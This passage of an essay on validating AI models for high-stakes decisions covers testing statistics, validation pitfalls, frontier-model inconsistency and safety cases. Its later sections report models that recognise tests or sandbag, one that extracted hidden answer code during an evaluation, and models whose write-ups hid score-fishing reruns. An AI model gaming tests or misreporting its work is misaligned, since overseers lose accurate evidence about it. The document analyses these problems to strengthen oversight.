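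A small test can still be worth running. If the model had to be one of the two kinds in the original example, wrong either 5 per cent or 25 per cent of the time, testing it on 50 patients would nearly settle which it was. If the hospital accepted no more than seven errors, almost every accurate model would pass, and so would about one poor model in twenty. The hospital needs the large numbers of patients when it has to tell a 9 per cent error rate from an 11 per cent one, or wants to know about rare errors and small groups.

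### Failure rates too low to test

Some decisions need failure rates so low that no feasible test can show them. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked this out at NASA for software such as flight controls. If the software may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it can fail on average only once in about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

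Developers can fix each bug they find and project the improvement forward, but this can still require an impractical amount of testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

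Running several programs and taking a majority vote would reduce errors if the programs failed independently. If three models each erred independently in 1 per cent of cases, at least two would be wrong together in only about 0.03 per cent. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can show that failures are independent at the very low rates required. Their objection is probably stronger for language models, because developers train them on much of the same text.

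Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by another route. If a system has worked without failure for some period, and nobody has other strong evidence about it, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length is only about even. Likewise, after 200 clean cases, someone who began by treating every error rate as equally likely should give slightly better than even odds that the next 200 will be clean. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related software highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

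Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system makes only one decision a day and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, they could reach the flight standard in about 16 months. The hospital's model also fits this description, since it advises on about 27 patients a day and could process thousands. But testers also have to know whether each answer is right. To show that fatal errors affect fewer than one patient in a million, the hospital would need 3 million cases without a fatal error, or 300 years' worth of its patients. If a specialist took ten minutes to judge each case, checking them all would take 500,000 hours.

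The hospital doesn't need a rate that low, because its doctors' own rate is much higher. The limit matters where current practice is already extremely safe, as in flying an airliner or shutting down a reactor. In those cases, a model could pass every feasible test and still be far more dangerous than what it replaced. A proponent would have to add other evidence, for example by showing that a simple, separate device limits what the model can do.

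### How a validation study can mislead

These calculations are valid only if the test cases are representative and marked correctly. Otherwise, a larger study makes people more confident in the wrong figure.

A developer that tests its own product has many chances to make it look better than it is. Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, supplied a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 27,697 of their hospital's patients and got 63 per cent. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Epic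 replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. A different alert level would have changed how many cases the model missed, but the 63 per cent doesn't depend on the alert level. Epic revised the model in 2022, so these figures describe an old version.

This flaw usually becomes apparent only when an outsider repeats the test and gets a worse result. Before then, a gatekeeper can ask how many tests the developer ran. A bad model with a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one of 20 unrelated tests, and the developer may publish only that one. Registering the method and pass mark in advance makes such selective reporting much harder.

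A test can also overstate a model's accuracy when the model's inputs give away the answer. A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, found that the Epic model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53 per cent, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the apparent skill may have come from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. The invented hospital could make the same mistake by giving its model notes that mention a booked bed. Testers can detect this problem by removing everything recorded after the moment of decision and checking whether accuracy collapses.

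The test questions themselves may have been in the model's training data, a particular danger with models trained on much of the internet. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known published set. Several models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, though the best models of the time showed little difference. To avoid this problem, the hospital could test the model on cases it treated after the developer finished training the model.

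The reference answers used to test a model are sometimes wrong. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, then a standard test of general knowledge for AI, contained errors. In the virology questions they checked, the figure was 57 per cent. If 5 per cent of a hospital's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to err in 5 per cent of cases, and a model that copies the doctors' mistakes will look better than it is. Hospitals are especially prone to this problem if they treat their doctors' decisions as the right answers. Specialists can find wrong reference answers by judging cases again without seeing either the model's answer or the original one. They should include some cases where the two agree, because checking only disagreements would miss every mistake the model shares with the doctors.

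A test can also use the wrong cases. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which described the equipment, not the illness. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too sick to move, so the word would be a useful clue at one hospital but misleading at another that used the machines differently. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Testing at a second site is therefore the most revealing check, and a large drop in performance there suggests that the first result depended on local conditions.

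Test data may also be cleaner than real data. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the 130 or more entries behind a COMPAS score, over half of the forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the share for forms with 130 entries is about 73 per cent (1 − 0.99^130). A study that corrected the forms first would test the system on cleaner data than courts use. Gatekeepers should look for cases that the researchers left out or tidied up, and ask what happened to them.

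Finally, a study can measure accuracy when the decision depends on outcomes. Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, went on sale in the United States in 1998 after studies suggested that it could help radiologists notice cancers they had missed. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared clinics before and after they adopted it. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found. Readers can easily spot this flaw because the study's report gives figures for the software but none for the patients.

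To avoid it, the invented hospital could give doctors the model's advice for a random half of patients and record what happened to every patient. Suppose it hoped to halve the share of patients wrongly sent home, from 2 per cent to 1. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 2,300 patients in each half, which is between five and six months of its ordinary intake.

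## Testing general-purpose frontier models

The hospital's trial would take five or six months, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended. The calculations behind such a trial assume that the system stays the same and that all the cases come from the same population. A blood test comes close to meeting both conditions. A frontier model is further from meeting them because it can answer the same question differently each time and its users decide what to ask it.

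### One model, many uses

Validating a model for one use does not validate it for another. Suppose the hospital's study goes well, and the model errs on 5 per cent of decisions about whom to keep in. A doctor who has come to like it then asks it for a child's dose of an antibiotic. The study contains no evidence about doses, so the model is still untested for that purpose.

A high general ranking doesn't show that a model can do a particular job well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps an index of models' overall capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on that index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Performance can also vary within a single job. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models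 designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Performance can also vary between groups of users. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, put common questions about the 2026 midterm elections to seven chatbots and search tools. When asked voting questions in Spanish, the tools refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

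Still, a gatekeeper doesn't have to treat every use as wholly unknown, because results on different tests are related. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed how 192 models did on eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions predicted the full score, at 1 to 3 per cent of the usual cost. A hospital might one day retest a model with so few questions, but someone would first have to show that the full score predicts mistakes with patients.

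A better reply is to narrow the use. The hospital could put the model behind a form that accepts only emergency notes and returns only "keep in" or "send home". The cases would then all be of one kind, so the usual statistics would apply. But the hospital would lose, at least for decisions about patients, the versatility that made the model attractive.

### Different answers to the same question

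*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants that change the names or the layout. They asked 18 models every question six times.

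The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole group right if it answered each of the four questions four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure the top five averaged 86 per cent. Small differences on a single try became large ones:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
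|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The right-hand column is less alarming for the hospital than it looks, because the hospital asks about each patient only once. Its error rate is therefore the single-try rate, which a random sample of patients measures without bias even if the answers vary. Inconsistency causes trouble when a tester repeats cases to make a small sample larger. Running 200 patients through the model five times produces 1,000 answers but still covers only 200 patients, and a tester who treated the answers as 1,000 independent cases would be far too confident in the result. One correct answer also doesn't show that the model can handle that patient reliably. Two patients with the same symptoms might get different advice because their doctors listed the symptoms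 in a different order.

The hospital could reduce the problem by running the model five times on each patient and using the majority answer. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time on a particular patient, the majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help with cases that the model always gets wrong. On average, about half the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues measured came from questions that a model failed on all six tries.

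Defenders of the models usually argue that people are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on AI examiners, collects evidence about human examiners. In a British clinical examination for doctors, the examiner's strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In another study, 28 markers of computing work hardly agreed despite sharing a marking scheme, and individual markers were inconsistent when they re-marked their own work. The paper concludes that "any examiner, human or AI, must be validated, not verified".

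*Humanity's First Exam* gives this defence some support, since people working without tools answered only 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. But the way the researchers chose the questions affected both the human and model scores. They kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They also dropped a group of questions if fewer than three out of four people had solved its original question, which raised the human score.

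### The product around the model

A model's answers depend on the instructions a company adds, the tools it provides, and how long it lets the model reason. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its rate of getting all 16 answers right on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but it hardly changed on questions about pictures. The surrounding software can matter as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of the model in unfamiliar game-like environments. It scored 62.7 per cent with software that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A vendor could therefore quote the higher score for a product whose software limits it to the lower level of performance.

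The voting study led to a public dispute of this kind. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Gardner reports that a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied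 that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle, because experts who tested five models through developer interfaces in early 2024 acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the public chatbots don't always give the same answers. But the nonprofit's comparison is more direct evidence about Claude, though it was internal, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. The two sides may also be arguing about different products, since the website's answers matter to voters and the API's matter to companies that build voting apps on Claude. The website was also changing. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude was expected to start answering questions about polling places and identification later that month, so a test at the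 start of October might not describe what voters saw at the end.

Testers also have to reproduce how users behave. When NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to support, all five declined at first, so a single-prompt test would have suggested that they reliably refuse. But four of them supplied lists of candidates after the reporters said they were in a hurry and tried two or three prompts.

A hospital can deal with configuration more easily than a journalist can, because it controls its own. It can keep the instructions, tools and settings constant, record them with the exact model version, and test the complete product with the doctors who will use it. The result then applies only to that product, not to others with the same brand name.

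### Versions that change during a study

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how quickly a study can go out of date. Its authors finished writing questions on 26 July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their November results came out after that date. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose the questions but could not include it in the final test, because by then requests for it went to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital might similarly find that it had validated one model and was using another.

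The simplest remedy is to freeze the model version. A hospital could contract with the developer to keep one version available and unchanged for two years, or run a downloadable model on its own computers, where nobody can withdraw it. Either way, the hospital gives up improvements. GPT-6 Astra, whose safety documentation dates from September 2026, got all 16 answers right in 83.4 per cent of groups, while GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 92.4 per cent.

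Automatic retesting lets the hospital update more often. It already knows the right answers for 200 past patients, so it could run each new version on those cases overnight. Suppose the approved version errs in 5 per cent of cases, and the hospital rejects any new version that makes more than 15 errors in the 200. An equally good version would nearly always pass. But a version with a 10 per cent error rate would still pass about one time in seven, so 200 cases can detect a large decline more reliably than a moderate one. The hospital would also need to add recent patients, or it might choose versions that happen to suit the old ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their methods could detect when a company had changed the model behind an API, which might tell a hospital when to retest if the developer had not announced the change.

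Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could retrain its X-ray software on images from a new scanner, as long as accuracy on a set test stayed above an agreed level.

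This works well for a company that controls its own model. A vendor that builds on someone else's frontier model can't describe what the developer will change next. It might instead describe the test that any replacement must pass, but a new model could fail in ways that nobody thought to test for with the old one. The FDA also has no precedent for accepting such a plan for generative AI, since it had not authorised any generative AI device by September 2026.

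### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how a system will behave in use only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. Sterilisers meet this condition, but some frontier models may not, because they show signs of distinguishing tests from ordinary work.

OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade or reward it. In a September 2026 addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company cautioned that seeing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to consider its findings on models' awareness of evaluation as well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute say that safety scores are hard to trust partly because models can detect tests. If a new model broke fewer rules in a test than its predecessor but remarked more often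 that it was being tested, it might have really improved, or it might behave better only in situations that look like tests. Counting such remarks doesn't show which is true, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose that a model errs in 2 per cent of the cases it recognises as tests and in 8 per cent of all others. If it recognises nine out of ten test cases, the study will report

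0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%

A model that errs less often when it thinks it is being tested might err in 2.6 per cent of cases in a study but 8 per cent in ordinary use, where it never thinks it is in a test. A study ten times as large would estimate the 2.6 per cent more precisely, but its result would be no closer to 8 per cent. Tests could also overstate the error rate, if a model did worse in them than in use. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

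A model can also raise its score by exploiting the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks. The model broke the rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so it was hard to tell what the model could do without breaking the rules. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though the finding is unfavourable to the company. METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

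These problems are more worrying for some uses than for others. Most of the evidence concerns misconduct or software tasks, and it doesn't show that models diagnose pneumonia differently in a test. A hospital can also make its test nearly indistinguishable from real work by running a silent trial. The model receives the notes of patients as they arrive, and nobody sees its advice until the hospital later compares it with what happened. The model would receive the same notes in real use, so they contain little that could reveal the test, and it can't look up the answers because they don't exist yet. Silent trials are less suitable for an agent that can send messages or move money, because testers have to either let it act or build a simulation that it might recognise. Statistical methods may help there, although those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected only naive sandbagging.

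### Questions without an answer key

Every method so far needs someone to mark the model's answers. The right answer about a hospital discharge usually becomes clear within weeks, but the right answer about strategy, or about which research to pursue, may take years to emerge or never emerge, since nobody sees what would have followed from the option not taken. Tests tend to avoid such questions, so high scores accumulate on the tasks that are easiest to mark. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that evaluations of AI research have been limited to narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify.

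When no outcome is available, testers can compare a model with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for proposals in AI safety research. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their estimated agreement was 53 per cent. To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimated another researcher would agree with the key 77 per cent of the time.

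The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the margin of error was about 10 points, so even that result is weak evidence of skill. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50 per cent that luck could explain their results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers.

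Even a high score wouldn't show that a model can tell which research will succeed, because the test measures agreement with researchers. If a model preferred an unfashionable proposal that later turned out to be the better one, TASTE would mark it wrong. TASTE also leaves out the proposals on which experts disagree, where a decision-maker most needs help. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limit. It compares models' ideas with what researchers went on to publish, and its appendix says that a close match doesn't by itself imply better research. In the same study, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged the unmatched AI proposals less feasible than unmatched human papers, so the AI proposals probably didn't go unmatched just because they were ahead of their time.

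Some questions of judgement have answers that can be checked if testers make the questions small enough. *TasteVal* (2026) asks models to choose and interpret experiments on tasks with a measurable result. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same computing budget, and the best model beat the standard set by the best human attempt. This is good evidence that models can direct a short series of experiments towards a known goal, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the goal. Hall and Myers found the same division in political science.

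Events eventually show how good a set of forecasts was, but a two-year forecast takes two years to score, and by then the developer may have retired the model. Testers can ask about past events instead, but they then have to make sure the model didn't learn the outcomes in training. That is easier when the question is what happened to an obscure prisoner than when it is who won an election. Short-term forecasts give quicker results, but skill at predicting next week's prices may not extend to predicting the next decade.

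### Why a model can't vouch for itself

It is dangerous for a gatekeeper to rely on a model's assessment of its own work, though this may be tempting when outcomes are slow and experts are expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that illustrates the danger. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on AI processors to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recently published method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain, after Epoch allowed for the slowness of Sol's method. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

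Both models' write-ups implied success. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The records show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both also presented existing ideas as new. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. The method was probably in its training data.

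The two original write-ups misled by omission, though Owen and Bye note that they were not directly untrue. Omissions are hard for a reader to spot, and Epoch's researchers found the problems only by checking the submissions themselves, which they could do because the task had a score. If the models had been advising a minister on strategy, there would have been nothing to check the same kind of write-up against. A future model might report on its own work more honestly, but confirming that would take a validation study comparing many of its reports with independent checks.

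### Which uses can be validated

Whether anyone can validate a use of a model depends mostly on whether a right answer exists, how soon people learn it, and how many similar cases there are, and less on the model's general ability.

| | Examples | What testers need |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be validated now** | Summarising an asylum interview; stating a voting deadline; marking abnormalities on an X-ray | A few hundred cases with known answers, and staff to mark them |
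| **Could be validated with effort** | Advising whom to keep in hospital; recommending treatment; forecasting reoffending | A frozen version, months or years of outcomes, and often a randomised trial |
| **Cannot be validated at present** | Choosing a national strategy or a research programme; forecasting an event with no close precedent; answering any medical question that occurs to a doctor | Outcomes or comparable cases that don't exist, or a use narrow enough to test |

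For uses in the top row, the obstacle to testing is usually money or attention. The Home Office could have found out how often its asylum summaries leave out an important fact by having caseworkers compare a few hundred of them with the full record. Election officials publish the deadlines that the chatbots got wrong, so the chatbots' answers could have been checked against them.

In the middle row, even a good study may validate less than its sponsor hopes. A parole board could test a frozen chatbot in days on the files of prisoners released several years ago, because the board already knows which of them reoffended. But the test would not show how accurate the chatbot is for prisoners whom earlier boards refused to release, and those may be the people the board most wants forecasts for.

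For uses in the bottom row, a default-exclusion rule effectively bans relying on the output until someone finds a way to test it. A minister could still read a model's memo on strategy and weigh its arguments, as long as officials can check the facts and the minister doesn't treat the recommendation itself as evidence. Sometimes part of the task can move to a higher row. A hospital can't validate a model for every medical question, but it could validate one for spotting dangerous combinations among the 300 drugs its pharmacy stocks.

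## Building a safety case before use

By now the hypothetical hospital could have a test on 200 past patients, a measurement of how often its doctors catch bad advice, and a contract that freezes the model version. None of these alone justifies using the model, and it isn't obvious that all three together do. A safety case sets out why the three together would be enough.

The Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* quotes issue 6 of the UK's defence standard 00-56, which requires the argument and evidence in a safety case to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe in a specific application and operating environment. Good test results alone don't meet this definition, because a safety case also needs an argument for why the results support the conclusion.

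### The parts of a safety case

The author works through six steps:

1. State the top claim, including how safe is safe enough.
2. Describe the setting in which the claim holds.
3. Split the claim into smaller ones, and explain why the top claim follows if they are all true.
4. Attach evidence to each of the smaller claims.
5. Record the doubts that remain.
6. Submit the case to a person or body with the power to refuse it.

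In British safety law, the target in the first step is usually a risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable". The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) explains that people must keep reducing a tolerable risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, and must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost.

The hospital's top claim might be that patients come to no more harm when the model advises doctors on whom to keep in hospital than when doctors decide alone. The claim would cover one version of the model, used for adult patients with typed notes by doctors who read its advice and make the decision.

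| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model errs less often than the doctors (10 per cent) | 10 errors on 200 past patients, so probably no more than about 8 per cent | The hospital's own doctors supplied the right answers |
| It wrongly sends home no more patients than the doctors do (2 per cent) | One of the 10 errors was a wrongful discharge | The true rate could still be 2.35 per cent |
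| Doctors catch some of its errors and rarely overturn good advice | They corrected 80 of 200 pieces of wrong advice and overturned 3 per cent of the right advice | They knew they were in a trial |
| The hospital would notice if the results got worse | A monthly audit, and a named doctor who can switch the model off | Patients who die at home may never reach the audit |

The first two claims together support the top claim. If the model makes fewer errors overall and no more of the dangerous ones, it does less harm, no matter how much worse a wrongful discharge is than a needless stay. The third claim is necessary because the doctors decide, and they could lose the model's advantage by overruling it. The fourth covers changes after the test.

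This evidence does not support the second claim. One wrongful discharge in 200 patients is a quarter of the doctors' rate, but the sample is too small to show that the true rate is below 2 per cent. The hospital would need a new test of at least 236 patients with no more than one wrongful discharge. Someone who looked only at the overall error rate would have approved the model.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore bar

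On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for every installation.

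The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, the regulator received well over 200 safety cases, and after a transitional period, operating an installation in British waters without an accepted case would be illegal. Writing for the regulator in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, Baily (1996) said that operators completed the change in November 1995. Existing platforms therefore kept working for more than two years while officials read their cases.

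This is a strong form of default exclusion, because an operator can't start work until the regulator accepts its case. Without such a rule, a hospital could use a model for years before an official reviewed it. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the Health and Safety Executive and a government minister act jointly as the authority that accepts a case. The operator can make some revisions alone, but Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains that a material change needs acceptance before it takes effect. Platforms change slowly enough for this to work, but a vendor that replaced its model every three months would spend much of its time waiting for permission.

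### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the danger.

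Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's description of the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that careful work would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as a "tick-box" exercise. In a later speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he recalled "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe", produced during funding cuts and reorganisation.

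Thirty years of flying provided real evidence, but mostly about common faults. Engineers added air-to-air refuelling partway through those years, so the early flights were weak evidence about the later aircraft. A vendor makes a similar mistake if it defends using a chatbot for hospital discharge decisions by citing millions of conversations without a complaint, when most were with an older version and few were about discharge.

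The ministry also helped write the safety case it then relied on, and having an independent adviser did not prevent the failure. Federal agencies that approve their own high-impact AI under the OMB memo are in a similar position.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", a name that puts the danger first. Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on the author's attitude. The right attitude is hard to write into a rule, since a regulator can require a document but can't require its author to be curious.

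### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the problem lies partly in the safety case format itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that the format invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers told to argue that a system is safe will look for signs that it is, and she would rather they look for ways it could cause harm. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

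*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 reply to Leveson on an engineers' mailing list, disputes this. Its author knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated them. This is one engineer's impression, and the comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both kinds of regulator equally.

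A more useful reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of building the case. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a case in four ways: whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how it stands up to challenge, and what risks remain. Challengers look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim if correct. The case's author has to answer each one or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the hospital, one defeater is that its own doctors supplied the reference answers, which a blind re-marking by outside specialists could address.

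Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which roughly means that they would not expect new information to change the decision. Engineers in this tradition usually want a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a frontier model that well, so its safety case will always contain doubts that only testing can reduce. Recording these doubts helps only if the gatekeeper is willing to refuse the case because of them.

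Reviewers can also check the reasoning for known fallacies. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a catalogue of them, based partly on a survey of real safety arguments. One is the argument from ignorance, as when a hospital concludes that its model has harmed nobody because nobody has complained. Another is the assumption that a whole system is safe because each part is. A model might read notes accurately and doctors might judge well, yet doctors using the model could do worse than doctors alone.

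Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a gatekeeper should be. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure of each of the hospital's four smaller claims. The chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, if the claims are independent, and could be anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent if they are not. With ten independent claims at the same confidence, it would fall to about 60 per cent. The calculation is a useful warning that a long argument can be weak even if every step looks strong, but it does not account for any claim that the author forgot to include.

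More elaborate methods have not solved this. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway studied 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice, because the inventors had usually offered a plausible example instead of an experiment. Rushby (2017) reports that when Graydon and Holloway altered those examples, every method could produce implausible answers. He thinks the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. A gatekeeper should therefore be suspicious of a proponent who offers a single confidence figure for the whole case.

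### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Nobody knows how many accidents safety cases prevent. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the evidence for their value "poor" and describes reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". The three reached this view even though they are researchers at the University of York, where much of the method originated. The main review of safety cases' effectiveness drew on earlier literature and interviews with users.

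Better evidence would be hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few managers would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. The offshore record doesn't settle the matter either, because safety cases were introduced alongside Cullen's other reforms.

Habli and colleagues point out that most safety activities lack this kind of proof. They think Leveson's worry about bias deserves consideration, but they reject another common criticism, that authors write safety cases only once the system is finished. They think the important question is whether the money would do more good elsewhere, for instance on following detailed technical standards. The hospital faces the same choice, since time its staff spend on the argument leaves less for marking test cases. Its four-row table took little time and exposed a gap in the testing that a 300-page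 version might have hidden.

### Clinical safety cases in England

Health software in England already needs a safety case under two standards that date from 2009. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess the clinical risks of its product and appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety. DCB0160 requires the organisation that uses the product to assess the risks in its own setting. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must share its safety case report with that organisation. A hospital can then use the manufacturer's report in its own assessment, but it can't reuse another hospital's assessment, because its patients and procedures may differ.

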